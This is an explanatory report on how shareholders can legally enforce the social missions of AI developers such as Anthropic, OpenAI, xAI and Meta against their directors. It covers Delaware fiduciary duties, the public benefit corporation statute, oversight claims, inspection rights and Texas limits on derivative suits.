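# How shareholders and others can enforce an AI company's social mission against its directors

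## What it takes to hold directors to a mission

Several companies that build advanced AI have written a social purpose into their legal documents. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has bound itself to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit dedicated to developing AI for the common good. A company's mission is the social purpose to which it has bound itself, whether in its founding documents, a trust or a contract. For a mission to bind directors legally, someone must have the right to challenge them in court when they neglect it, and the judge must have a rule to apply and a remedy to give.

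Most of the relevant law is American state law. A company chooses which state to organise in, and that state's law governs the dealings between its directors and owners, wherever its offices are. Large companies have long favoured Delaware, which has a specialised business court, the Court of Chancery. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all organised there.

### Who runs a corporation

Shareholders own a corporation but do not manage it. They elect a board of directors, which makes the major decisions and appoints officers, such as the chief executive, to run the business day to day. Shareholders also vote on a short list of fundamental changes, such as mergers. An unhappy shareholder can also sell their shares, campaign for change or go to court.

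The corporation's basic document is its charter, or certificate of incorporation, which the founders file publicly with the state. Delaware requires every charter to state a purpose, but the founders may write only that the company will engage in any lawful business, and most do. A charter can instead limit the company to a narrower purpose. It can also create classes of shares with unequal votes or let one class choose certain directors.

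Founders who want their company's social purpose to have some legal force can form a benefit corporation, a for-profit corporation whose directors must by law weigh a public benefit as well as profit. Delaware's version is the public benefit corporation (PBC). Its charter names a specific public benefit, and its directors must balance that benefit with the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects.

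### What directors owe

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty on someone else's behalf. Care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, and loyalty requires them to act in good faith and not put their own interests first. In an ordinary corporation, directors owe these duties to the company and its shareholders, though a Meta shareholder tried to broaden them in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that a nonprofit corporation has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes.

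Directors' duty of loyalty includes a duty of oversight. Delaware boards must maintain systems to monitor risks that *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a set of slides for a conference in Hamburg, calls "mission-critical". Here "mission" means whatever the business depends on, such as food safety at an ice-cream maker, rather than a social mission. The slides argue that verdicts over harmful products will bring the safety of AI users under this duty. In March 2026, for example, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that had harmed a teenage user, and a board can hardly dismiss a verdict like that as ordinary business risk. The argument may well be right for harms that lead to lawsuits against the company. The duty is less helpful for harms to the wider world that never affect the company's finances, and it requires directors to pay attention to risks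 but doesn't dictate what they conclude.

Courts apply all these duties with restraint. Suppose an AI company's board approves the release of a new model although its safety team has asked for three more months of tests. If the directors informed themselves, had no personal stake and honestly thought the release was right, a Delaware court will not ask whether it was wise. This is the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors met those conditions. A shareholder can overcome the presumption by proving, for example, that most of the directors stood to profit personally from the release in a way other shareholders did not. The court then applies a much harsher test, "entire fairness", under which the directors have to prove that they dealt fairly.

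Suppose instead that the directors had no conflict of interest but approved the release without reading anything. They may have breached the duty of care, but they would probably pay no damages, because Delaware lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness. Most large companies have such a clause, called an exculpation clause. It does not cover disloyalty or bad faith, so a shareholder who wants money from directors has to prove something worse than negligence. A court can still order directors to do something or to stop doing it.

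### Whose lawsuit it is

Shareholders can bring a direct suit over a wrong done to them personally, or a derivative suit on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. Delaware courts tell the two apart by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive the remedy. A board that denies shareholders a vote promised in the charter has wronged the shareholders, who can sue directly. Bad management harms the company first, and the shareholders only because their shares lose value, so a claim about it is normally derivative and any damages go to the company.

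A shareholder bringing a derivative suit must also first ask the board to sue, or show why asking would be futile, because the claim belongs to the company and the board ordinarily decides what the company does with its claims. Asking seldom leads to a suit. The business judgment rule protects a board that refuses, and in Delaware a shareholder who asks also concedes that the board was fit to consider the request.

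Most plaintiffs therefore argue that making the request would be futile. Before they can use the court's power to question witnesses, they have to set out specific facts showing that at least half of the directors could not consider the request impartially. Directors fail this test if they gained personally from the alleged wrong, face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lack independence from someone who gained or faces that liability. If an exculpation clause in the charter rules out damages for carelessness, accusing directors of carelessness does not put them at risk of liability, so it does not show that the request would be futile.

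Damages in a derivative suit compensate the company for its loss, which makes them an awkward remedy for a neglected mission. If the board in the example released its under-tested model and the model sold well, the company has no obvious loss to recover, even if the release harmed others. A shareholder who cares about the mission will usually want a different remedy.

### Five questions about any mission

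How much legal force a mission has depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Who may enforce it? The legal right to bring a particular lawsuit is standing. In a nonprofit, usually only the directors and the state's attorney general have it. In a Delaware PBC, shareholders can sue over the directors' balancing if they meet an ownership threshold, generally 2% of the shares. Companies can also narrow the route to court themselves. SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns the AI developer xAI, sends shareholder disputes to the Texas Business Court and to arbitration, and bars investors from suing as a class. Lawyers who spoke to Law360 for *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* expect challenges to that untested arrangement.

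2. What exactly do the directors owe? A duty to consider safety is weaker than a duty to put safety first, and a promise to take one defined step, such as an outside audit, is easier to enforce than either.

3. How strictly will a court look? Under the business judgment rule the plaintiff nearly always loses. Under entire fairness the directors have the harder task. A judge who is reading a contract has less reason to defer to anyone, since the question is what the parties agreed.

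4. What can the court order? It might award damages, declare that the directors broke their duty, or issue an injunction, an order to act or to stop acting. An injunction comes closest to protecting a mission, but only if the plaintiff learns of the decision in time.

5. Who can change the rules? A mission in a charter lasts only as long as the people with the power to amend the charter want it to. In Delaware an amendment normally takes a board proposal and the holders of a majority of the votes.

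Shareholders can approve a charter amendment without holding a meeting, as Meta's did in October 2026. On the advice of a committee of independent directors, Meta's board proposed a new charter that creates a class of non-voting shares. Entities through which Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, holds stock had about 56.1% of the votes, and they approved the charter in writing on October 20. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), the notice prepared for its other shareholders, says that there would be no meeting and that they did not need to do anything.

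### Safety-minded shareholders and their votes

A safety-minded shareholder wants the company to put AI safety ahead of some profit. Some employees may fit this description, since AI companies pay them partly in stock and some joined because of the mission. Early backers may have invested for the same reason. Foundations can hold shares too, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of OpenAI's for-profit company. Ordinary savers can now buy shares in Anthropic, which set aside up to 20% of the shares in its November 2026 stock market debut for retail investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

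None of these groups reliably prioritizes safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that employees with equity are among the strongest forces pushing an AI company towards profit. Its main evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. The episode fits the argument, though employees may also have had other motives, such as loyalty to Altman or distrust of a board that had explained little.

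Even a committed shareholder may have no meaningful vote. Billy Perrigo of Time reported in 2024 that Amazon and Google, which had together invested about $6 billion in Anthropic, held no voting shares, and neither did the investors in one of its early funding rounds. When Anthropic went public, it had five classes of common stock and offered the public only one, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

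When shares carry unequal votes, the holders of most of a company's shares can be outvoted even if they all vote together. At SpaceX, each Class A share, the kind the public can buy, has one vote, and each Class B share has ten. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists about 8.2 billion Class A and 5.3 billion Class B shares in mid-October, which gave Class A holders about 61% of the shares but 13% of the votes. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board by themselves, and SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, warned investors that Elon Musk would control the outcome of shareholder votes.

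Equal votes would not fully protect a mission either. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, whose theory gives *Amoral Drift* its title, imagine a bidder who offers a high price for a company and plans to raise profits by dropping its social commitments. A shareholder with a small holding may dislike the plan but has almost no chance of deciding the outcome, so they feel little responsibility for the damage and sell. Directors who foresee this may drop the commitments themselves so that a bidder has nothing to gain.

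### Permission and obligation

Much of the public discussion of missions confuses a rule that lets directors give up profit with a rule that requires them to. In the model release example, if the board grants the safety team its three months and a competitor gets ahead, an investor might sue over the lost profit. A rule that permits the delay is all the directors need in their defence. But if the board refuses the three months, anyone who objects needs an obligation that the directors have broken, and a rule that only permits the delay doesn't create one.

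Ordinary corporate law already gives directors wide discretion. The business judgment rule protects a decision to delay a product as much as a decision to rush it, at least where the directors can connect the delay to the company's long-term interest. For that reason, some of the scholars surveyed in *Amoral Drift* consider the PBC form nearly redundant. The form does add certainty, because directors no longer have to present every sacrifice as good business in the long run.

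The public benefit corporation (PBC) statute requires directors to balance shareholders' interests with the company's public benefit, but it doesn't fix how much weight each gets, and it applies the business judgment rule to the balance they strike. Directors therefore have to weigh the mission but remain largely free to find that profit outweighs it. Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, described Anthropic as "required to balance" the two, which matches the statute's wording. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, came closer to the practical effect when he told Time that PBC status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". He also said that, to his knowledge, the public had no way to sue over it.

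A firmer obligation has to come from somewhere else, such as charity law, a contract, or an agreement among the owners that ranks the mission above profit.

### The legal forms in late 2026

Of five leading American developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs). OpenAI became one in October 2025. It remained technically under its nonprofit's control, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*. Anthropic gives its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, a role in choosing directors. But its founders will largely keep control through a special share, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

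xAI moved the other way. It was a benefit corporation in Nevada for about a year, gave up that status, and in February 2026 became part of SpaceX. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk confirms SpaceX has acquired xAI* (2026) cites Nevada records that list SpaceX as its "managing member". That title belongs to a limited liability company (LLC), a business entity governed mainly by a contract among its owners. In July xAI took the name SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*.

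| Developer | Legal form | Listing and control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC | Confidential filing for a listing in June 2026; under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC | On Nasdaq since November 2026; founders' special share and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Subsidiary of SpaceX, a Texas corporation; apparently an LLC | SpaceX on Nasdaq since June 2026; Musk controls the shareholder vote |
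| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation founded in Delaware in 2015 | Alphabet publicly traded |
| Meta | Ordinary Delaware corporation | Publicly traded; Zuckerberg's entities hold about 56% of the votes |

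## Meta: what shareholders can do when the charter names no mission

Meta's charter does not commit the company to a social purpose. A shareholder who thinks the board is neglecting safety therefore has to rely on the duties that directors of any Delaware corporation owe, which favour profit. A court put this most bluntly in a dispute over Craigslist, a classified advertising website whose managers had little interest in making more money.

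### The default rule: eBay v. Newmark

Craigslist was a for-profit corporation, but its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, ran it largely as a community service. They charged only for job postings in some cities and apartment listings in New York. A third shareholder had pressed them since 2002 to charge for more, and in 2004 he sold his shares to eBay. eBay paid $32 million in total, including $8 million each to Newmark and Buckmaster, and came to own 28.4% of Craigslist.

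Three years later eBay launched a competing site, as its agreement with the other shareholders allowed. Newmark and Buckmaster asked eBay to sell its stake. When it refused, they used their control of the board to do three things:

- They adopted a "poison pill", a device that makes it ruinously expensive for anyone to build up a large block of shares. It stopped eBay from buying more shares and from selling its stake whole to one buyer.
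- They changed the election rules so that eBay could no longer choose a director by itself.
- They offered new shares to any shareholder who gave Craigslist the first chance to buy that shareholder's stock. Both men accepted and eBay declined, so its stake shrank to 24.9%.

eBay sued. Newmark and Buckmaster defended the pill as a way to protect Craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths, when their heirs might sell to eBay. Directors can use a poison pill to keep themselves in power, so Delaware courts examine one more closely than an ordinary business decision. The directors must show that they reasonably perceived a threat to the company and responded in proportion.

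Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, found that they had shown neither. He admired their wish to serve communities, but held that a for-profit corporation should not be used for purely philanthropic ends when other shareholders want a return. Its directors must promote its value for shareholders, and "the 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that." He cancelled the poison pill and the share offer but left the new election rules in place.

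The ruling restricts directors less than its language suggests. Chandler also found that the two men's real motive was to punish eBay for competing, which would have been a serious problem for the pill whatever the law on missions. He did not order Craigslist to charge for anything, and he accepted that, under the business judgment rule, courts will not question a rational judgment that higher wages, charitable gifts or a particular culture will eventually benefit shareholders.

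Directors can't pursue a mission for its own sake at the expense of shareholders who object. Meta's board could safely delay a new AI model on the grounds that an accident might ruin the company's reputation. It would be in much more legal trouble if its minutes recorded that the delay would permanently cost shareholders money and that the board accepted the loss. Either way, a safety-minded shareholder can't use the rule to force a delay.

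### Investors who own the whole market: McRitchie v. Zuckerberg

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, tried to use the directors' duty to shareholders as a reason for restraint. In June 2023 institutions owned 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and many of those institutions are legally required to diversify. Diversified investors do well when the whole economy does well. If Meta earns an extra $1 billion by causing $2 billion of damage to other businesses, such investors are probably worse off. McRitchie concluded that directors who owe duties to "stockholders" must consider how their company affects the economy as a whole.

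A negative externality is harm that a business causes but does not pay for, such as pollution. McRitchie's complaint took its examples of such harm from internal Meta documents that a whistleblower had disclosed. In one, Meta's researchers reported that Instagram use worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. Others described a change to Facebook's algorithm that increased engagement but also spread misinformation and abuse. When shareholders made proposals about these kinds of harm in 2022, the board opposed the proposals and cited $5 billion of spending on safety. Meta had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021.

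McRitchie also argued that the directors had a conflict of interest. Mark Zuckerberg held Meta stock worth about $67.6 billion, and Meta's guidelines required even its outside directors to own at least $750,000 of it. They all gained when Meta prospered at the expense of other companies, while diversified shareholders lost. If the court had agreed, the directors would have had to prove that their decisions were entirely fair.

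Meta's directors did not deny that they ran the company for its own value, and said that the law required them to. Laster (2024), in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, agreed and dismissed the case before trial. Directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company. The judge wrote that this point was so basic that no Delaware court had felt the need to state it. Decisions of the Delaware Supreme Court depend on it, and a lower court must follow them. The claim of an alleged conflict failed for the same reason, since directors with a fortune in Meta stock have the same interests as other shareholders have as investors in Meta.

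Laster called externalities "a serious concern" but thought corporate law a poor tool against them, because a company that disliked stricter duties in Delaware could organise in another state. It could not escape regulation of the harmful activity itself that way, at least within one country. This is a good argument for leaving pollution to regulators, but it is less help to a shareholder worried about a technology that legislators have barely begun to regulate.

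The case depended entirely on whose interests the directors had to serve. Laster wrote that Meta's exculpation clause would not have protected the directors if McRitchie had been right about their duty, because directors who knowingly pursue the wrong goal may be acting in bad faith. A charter that changed the goal could therefore expose directors to a serious claim, and Laster described three ways to write such a charter.

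The founders could limit the company's purpose to business that does not cause the harm in question. A plaintiff could then ask a court to declare any act outside that purpose void. The founders could instead allow the directors to use their powers only for the benefit of a chosen group. Or they could explicitly redirect the directors' duties, as Delaware's public benefit corporation statute does for companies that choose that form.

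The sample clauses in the opinion protect diversified investors, but the reasoning is not specific to them, so founders could presumably write a similar clause about AI safety. However, the judge was offering suggestions and was not ruling on a real clause. The suggestions also do not help a minority shareholder at Meta, because Zuckerberg's entities have enough votes to block any charter amendment.

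### The oversight claim

Shareholders have a better chance when directors have ignored serious trouble inside the company. Lawyers call such a suit a Caremark claim, after a 1996 Court of Chancery decision about a healthcare company. The claim is either that the directors made no real effort to set up a system that would alert them to a major risk, or that they had warnings, known as red flags, and consciously did nothing about them.

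For years courts dismissed nearly all such claims early. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court revived one in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people had died. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and its minutes showed no sign that the reports had reached it. Blue Bell argued that it followed food regulations and that managers briefed the board on operations. The court held that this was not enough, because directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to the business. For a company that only makes ice cream, food safety is plainly one of those risks.

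An oversight claim is normally derivative. The plaintiff first has to find out what the directors knew, usually by inspecting company records. The complaint must then set out specific facts suggesting bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing to do their job. If those facts are strong enough to put the directors at real risk of personal liability, the plaintiff doesn't have to ask the board to sue first. At trial the plaintiff has to prove the bad faith and show what it cost the company, for example in fines.

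The Facebook privacy suit went through all of these stages except the last. In 2018 it emerged that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook was already under a 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to protect its users' privacy. In 2019 the company agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion. Shareholders accused the board of repeatedly failing to stop privacy violations, and of overpaying the FTC to spare Zuckerberg from personal liability. Their case was about as strong as such cases get, because they could point to a legal obligation that the directors knew about, a series of warnings and a very large payment.

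The trial began on July 16, 2025. It was the first trial of Caremark claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026), and the parties settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to take the stand. The settlement amount, $190 million, became public in November 2025. Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors' Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025) explained that the money would go to Meta, not to individual investors. The board also agreed to change its policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and whistleblowers, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*. The court had approved the deal by early April 2026.

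Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs originally sought at least $7 billion and that insurers would pay under the deal. The settlement came seven years after the suit began and was less than 3% of that sum. The parties settled before the judge ruled, so nobody knows whether the board broke its duty. Still, few other shareholder suits have come so close to making a founder with voting control answer questions in court about how he ran the company.

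### Lawbreaking and lawful risk

The Facebook plaintiffs got as far as they did because they could point to violations of the law. Delaware lets corporations pursue only lawful business by lawful acts. In *McRitchie*, Laster rejected some economists' argument that managers should treat a fine as a price and break the law whenever the profit is larger. He wrote that the theory "gets an F in a class on Delaware corporate law." A director who knowingly lets the company break the law for profit, however large, is disloyal, and the business judgment rule gives no protection.

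Lawful risks are different, because shareholders elect directors to decide which of them to take. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed an oversight claim against the directors of Citigroup, which had lost billions on subprime mortgages. The plaintiffs had pointed to many warnings, but these were signs of a worsening market, not of wrongdoing inside the bank. If judges had let the claim proceed, they would have had to decide with hindsight how much risk a bank should take.

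McRitchie's suit also included an oversight claim. He alleged that Meta had no system for monitoring the damage it did to its shareholders' other investments, and that newspaper articles about its products were red flags. The claim failed with the rest of the case because the oversight duty protects the company, not its shareholders' other investments.

In the earlier example, the board releases a new AI model without the extra tests its safety team wanted. If no law requires the tests, an oversight claim will almost certainly fail, because the directors heard a warning about a lawful risk and decided to take it. If a statute does require them and the directors know that the company is skipping them, the same release could support a claim even if the model is very profitable. Every new AI safety law therefore gives shareholders something to enforce. The case is harder when a board never discusses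 safety while injured users are winning lawsuits against the company. After *Marchand*, shareholders could argue that safety is as central to an AI developer as clean ice cream was to Blue Bell. The argument is stronger for a company that sells little except AI models than for Meta, which earns substantially all its revenue from advertising.

### The right to inspect records

All of this depends on evidence that the plaintiff must have before filing the complaint. The main way to get it is to inspect the company's books and records, which the Delaware Code allows any shareholder to do, however small their holding. The shareholder has to make a written demand under oath and describe a proper purpose, meaning one reasonably related to their interest as a shareholder. Investigating possible wrongdoing by directors can qualify if there is some evidence of it, but a general concern for public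 safety probably would not. If the company refuses, or does not reply within five business days, the shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

In March 2025 Delaware narrowed this right through a law known as SB 21. The inspection statute had not defined "books and records", and judges had sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails when the formal records were thin. The statute now lists what the term covers. The most important items for someone investigating a board are the minutes of its meetings, the materials directors received for their decisions, and the questionnaires they fill in about their independence. The list also includes the charter, the bylaws, and recent financial statements and messages to shareholders.

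A court can order a company to produce other records only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by "clear and convincing evidence" that those specific records are essential. This is hard to prove about a document the shareholder has never seen. The rule is less strict when a company lacks basic records such as minutes, and a court can then order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

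A shareholder investigating AI safety can probably obtain the safety team's request for more tests if it went to the board in writing, but probably not if the team sent it to the chief executive, who never passed it on. That message may be the best evidence of what went wrong. Omissions from the formal records can still be useful. The Blue Bell plaintiffs built much of their case on minutes that did not mention listeria, and minutes with no discussion of model safety could serve the same purpose.

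### Deals with a controlling shareholder

SB 21 also made it easier to protect deals in which directors or a controlling shareholder have a conflict of interest. Suppose Zuckerberg privately owned an AI laboratory with lax safety practices and Meta's board wanted to buy it. A shareholder who objected to those practices would have had little chance of challenging them directly, but could have challenged the deal because of Zuckerberg's conflict. Before SB 21, under a 2024 Delaware Supreme Court decision, the business judgment rule protected such a deal only if both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders had approved it. Otherwise the defendants had to prove that the deal was entirely fair.

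For most such deals, either approval is now enough, but a deal in which the controlling shareholder takes the company private still needs both. Skadden (2026) pointed out that a deal that qualifies is safe from court orders as well as from damages. A shareholder therefore could not get an injunction to stop Meta's purchase. If the board obtains neither approval, a court will still ask whether the deal was fair.

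Shareholders challenged these protections under Delaware's constitution in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, but the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against them on February 27, 2026. According to Reed Smith, the court held that SB 21 did not unlawfully strip the Court of Chancery of its traditional powers or unlawfully cancel claims that had already arisen. Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026) noted that the decision covered only sections 1 and 3 of the law. The court did not rule on the limits on inspecting records, which are in section 2.

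### Texas and SpaceX

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, the owner of a single share can bring a derivative suit if they already owned it at the time of the alleged wrong. Texas, which competes with Delaware for companies, passed a law in 2025 that allows a much higher minimum. A company listed on a stock exchange can require a plaintiff to own as much as 3% of its shares, though shareholders can combine their holdings to meet the requirement, as Sidley explained.

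Southwest Airlines adopted a 3% rule two days after the law took effect, according to Babcock's *How Gusinsky Helps Pave the Way to Y'all Street* (2026). Vladimir Gusinsky sued the airline's directors although he owned 100 of its roughly 491 million shares and the rule required almost 15 million. A federal court in Texas enforced the rule and dismissed his case in March 2026 (Gibson Dunn, *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits*, 2026).

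SpaceX, xAI's owner, also adopted the full 3%. At the price in its June 2026 prospectus (*S-1/A*), a 3% stake was worth about $53 billion. Using a slightly lower valuation, Fortune (2026) concluded that only Elon Musk would be likely to own enough stock to sue. Musk runs the company and would be the most obvious defendant. Other shareholders could pool their shares, but in practice they would have to recruit several of the world's largest fund managers. SpaceX acknowledged that the rule could face further court challenges.

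A group that reached 3% would also have to overcome Texas's version of the business judgment rule by proving that a director breached a duty through fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Shareholders could therefore still sue over deliberate lawbreaking at xAI. It would be harder to hold a board liable for merely ignoring warnings, because the plaintiffs would have to show that its inaction was intentional misconduct.

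SpaceX's bylaws also restrict shareholder proposals, a much milder form of pressure than a lawsuit. Sponsors must have held 3% of the voting shares for at least six months and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Meta's shareholders brought four proposals about the company's harms to its 2022 annual meeting, over the board's opposition. At SpaceX, a similar proposal about xAI's models would need backers with about $53 billion of stock to reach a vote.

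## Delaware's public benefit corporation law: who may sue, and for what

James McRitchie could not hold Meta's directors liable for harm outside the company. Delaware's public benefit corporation (PBC) statute widens directors' duties at companies that choose that form, but only shareholders who own enough stock can enforce those duties.

The rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code, in the *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter. The rest of Delaware corporate law, including the right to inspect records, applies to a PBC unless one of these sections changes it.

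### The stated benefit

Section 362 requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. It defines a public benefit broadly, as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on any people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. The benefit can be scientific, medical, artistic, religious or of almost any other kind.

*Public Benefit Corporations (DE)*, a guide for lawyers (Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo, 2020), advises companies to choose a public benefit narrower than the general good but broad enough that the charter won't need frequent amendment. Its example is a company that provides schoolchildren with nutritious meals. A shareholder could check whether such a company was still providing them.

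Anthropic's promise to develop advanced AI responsibly is much harder to check. A board could defend rushing out a powerful model by arguing that humanity is better off with a responsible developer in the lead, or defend delaying it by arguing that responsible developers test first. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), doubted that people immersed in Silicon Valley would ask the right questions about what benefits the public.

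### The balancing requirement

Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and its stated public benefit, without giving any of them priority. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo count employees, creditors, customers and suppliers among the people affected. For an AI developer, this group could be far larger and might include people whose jobs its models replace.

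The statute doesn't define "balances". David Yosifon, in *Director Primacy to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation*, argues that directors don't have to give each interest equal weight. He thinks the statute requires them "to do ethics" by deciding for themselves how much each interest matters.

Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo describe two kinds of claim that a shareholder could bring. The first is that the directors stopped pursuing one of the three interests, or pursued it so weakly that they were consciously disregarding it. The second is that the directors pursued all three but made a trade-off that no rational person would make.

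If a PBC's board approved the release of a new AI model and the minutes showed that it discussed only revenue, a shareholder could use them to support a claim that the board had stopped pursuing the mission. If the board instead read the safety team's request for more tests, debated it for an hour and released the model anyway, the shareholder would have to show that the decision was irrational. Section 365(b) makes this very difficult, because it protects an informed and disinterested decision unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would approve it. The Court of Chancery applied that protection for the first time in July 2026 and dismissed the case, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*.

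### The report every two years

Section 366 requires a PBC to send its shareholders a statement about its public benefit at least once every two years. It must cover the following:

- the objectives the board has set for promoting the benefit and the interests of the people affected
- the standards the board has adopted to measure progress
- factual information, based on those standards, about whether the company met the objectives
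- an assessment of its success

The board sets the standards for measuring the company's progress on its mission and then assesses that progress itself. A cautious board will choose standards that are easy to meet, and companies have been vague about their missions elsewhere too. Yosifon cites the law professor Michael Dorff, who read the securities filings of several listed PBCs and found no meaningful detail about how any board intended to balance its purpose against profit.

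Still, the statement can be useful evidence. If a board adopts a standard requiring outside testing before every major release, and then reports that it skipped the tests twice, a shareholder can cite that standard against it. Anyone who owns even one share is entitled to the statement. The company doesn't have to publish it, though a listed company could hardly keep it secret after sending it to all its shareholders.

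A company's charter or bylaws can also require it to report more often than the law requires, make the statement public, use an outside organisation's standard, or obtain regular outside certification. A court can determine much more easily whether a company has obtained a certificate than whether it has benefited humanity.

### No duty to outsiders

The people the mission is meant to help have no right to enforce it. Under section 365(b), the mission does not make directors owe a duty to anyone who has an interest in the stated benefit or is affected by the company's conduct.

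Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026) quotes the OpenAI Charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Despite its name, the Charter is a statement of principles, not the company's certificate of incorporation. The PBC statute creates no fiduciary duty to humanity for OpenAI's directors.

If a PBC releases a dangerous model, people injured by the model may be able to sue the company under product liability law, and customers may be able to sue it for breach of contract. But only stockholders can sue the directors for failing to balance stockholders' financial interests with the company's public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. Employees and safety charities that own no stock cannot bring that claim.

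### Section 367, phrase by phrase

Owning stock is not enough by itself. Section 367 sets an ownership threshold, and most of it is one long sentence.

- "Any action to enforce the balancing requirement" limits the threshold to suits about balancing. On this wording, someone with a single share could still inspect records, demand an overdue statement under section 366 or challenge a founder's self-dealing. Yosifon disagrees, at least about derivative suits. He thinks that balancing is the whole of a PBC director's job, so every derivative suit is about balancing. The narrower reading seems better, since ordinary corporate law applies wherever the PBC sections don't change it.
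- "Including any individual, derivative or any other type of action" stops shareholders from avoiding the threshold by presenting their claim as a direct suit.
- "Individually or collectively" lets shareholders combine their holdings. They must all be plaintiffs, so the shares of a sympathetic fund that stays out of the case don't count.
- "As of the date of instituting such action" means that the plaintiffs must meet the threshold on the day they file. On this wording, a later fall in the share price should not end the case.
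- "At least 2% of the corporation's outstanding shares" is the test for a private company. It counts shares, not votes, and an employee's unexercised stock options are not outstanding shares.
- "The lesser of" applies to listed companies. Their shareholders need 2% of the shares or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is smaller. A 2% stake is worth less than $2 million only if the whole company is worth less than $100 million, so at any large listed company the threshold is $2 million.

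Section 367 ends by preserving the other conditions for derivative suits, such as owning stock at the time of the alleged wrong.

Until 2020, the section mentioned only derivative suits. The text in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) had the same two figures and said that shareholders who met them could "maintain a derivative lawsuit" to enforce the balancing requirement. A shareholder with 100 shares could have argued that a direct suit had no minimum shareholding, and the company could have replied that the statute allowed only derivative suits. According to Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*, the 2020 amendments clarified that the threshold applies to any lawsuit over balancing.

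### From $19.3 billion to $2 million

The private and listed tests differ enormously for a company as valuable as Anthropic. In mid-2026, while it was still private, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* put its value at nearly $1 trillion, and inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* put it at $965 billion. Two percent of $965 billion is $19.3 billion. Only founders and the largest investors could have held that much, and they had better ways to influence the company than a lawsuit.

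Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company was valued at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*), so a 2% stake had grown to about $26 billion. But the $2 million test now applied, and about 20,600 shares were enough to meet it.

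| | Value of the company | Value of 2% | Stock a plaintiff needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic while private, mid-2026 | $965 billion | $19.3 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Anthropic after its first day on Nasdaq | $1.3 trillion | $26 billion | $2 million |

The valuation in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) is higher because it is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares the company may have to issue later. Section 367 counts only outstanding shares. The difference no longer matters at Anthropic, because $2 million is less than 2% of either valuation.

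The number of shares a plaintiff needs changes with the share price. At the offering price of $83, $2 million of stock was about 24,100 shares. Anyone who plans to sue is safer owning somewhat more than the minimum, in case the price falls before they file.

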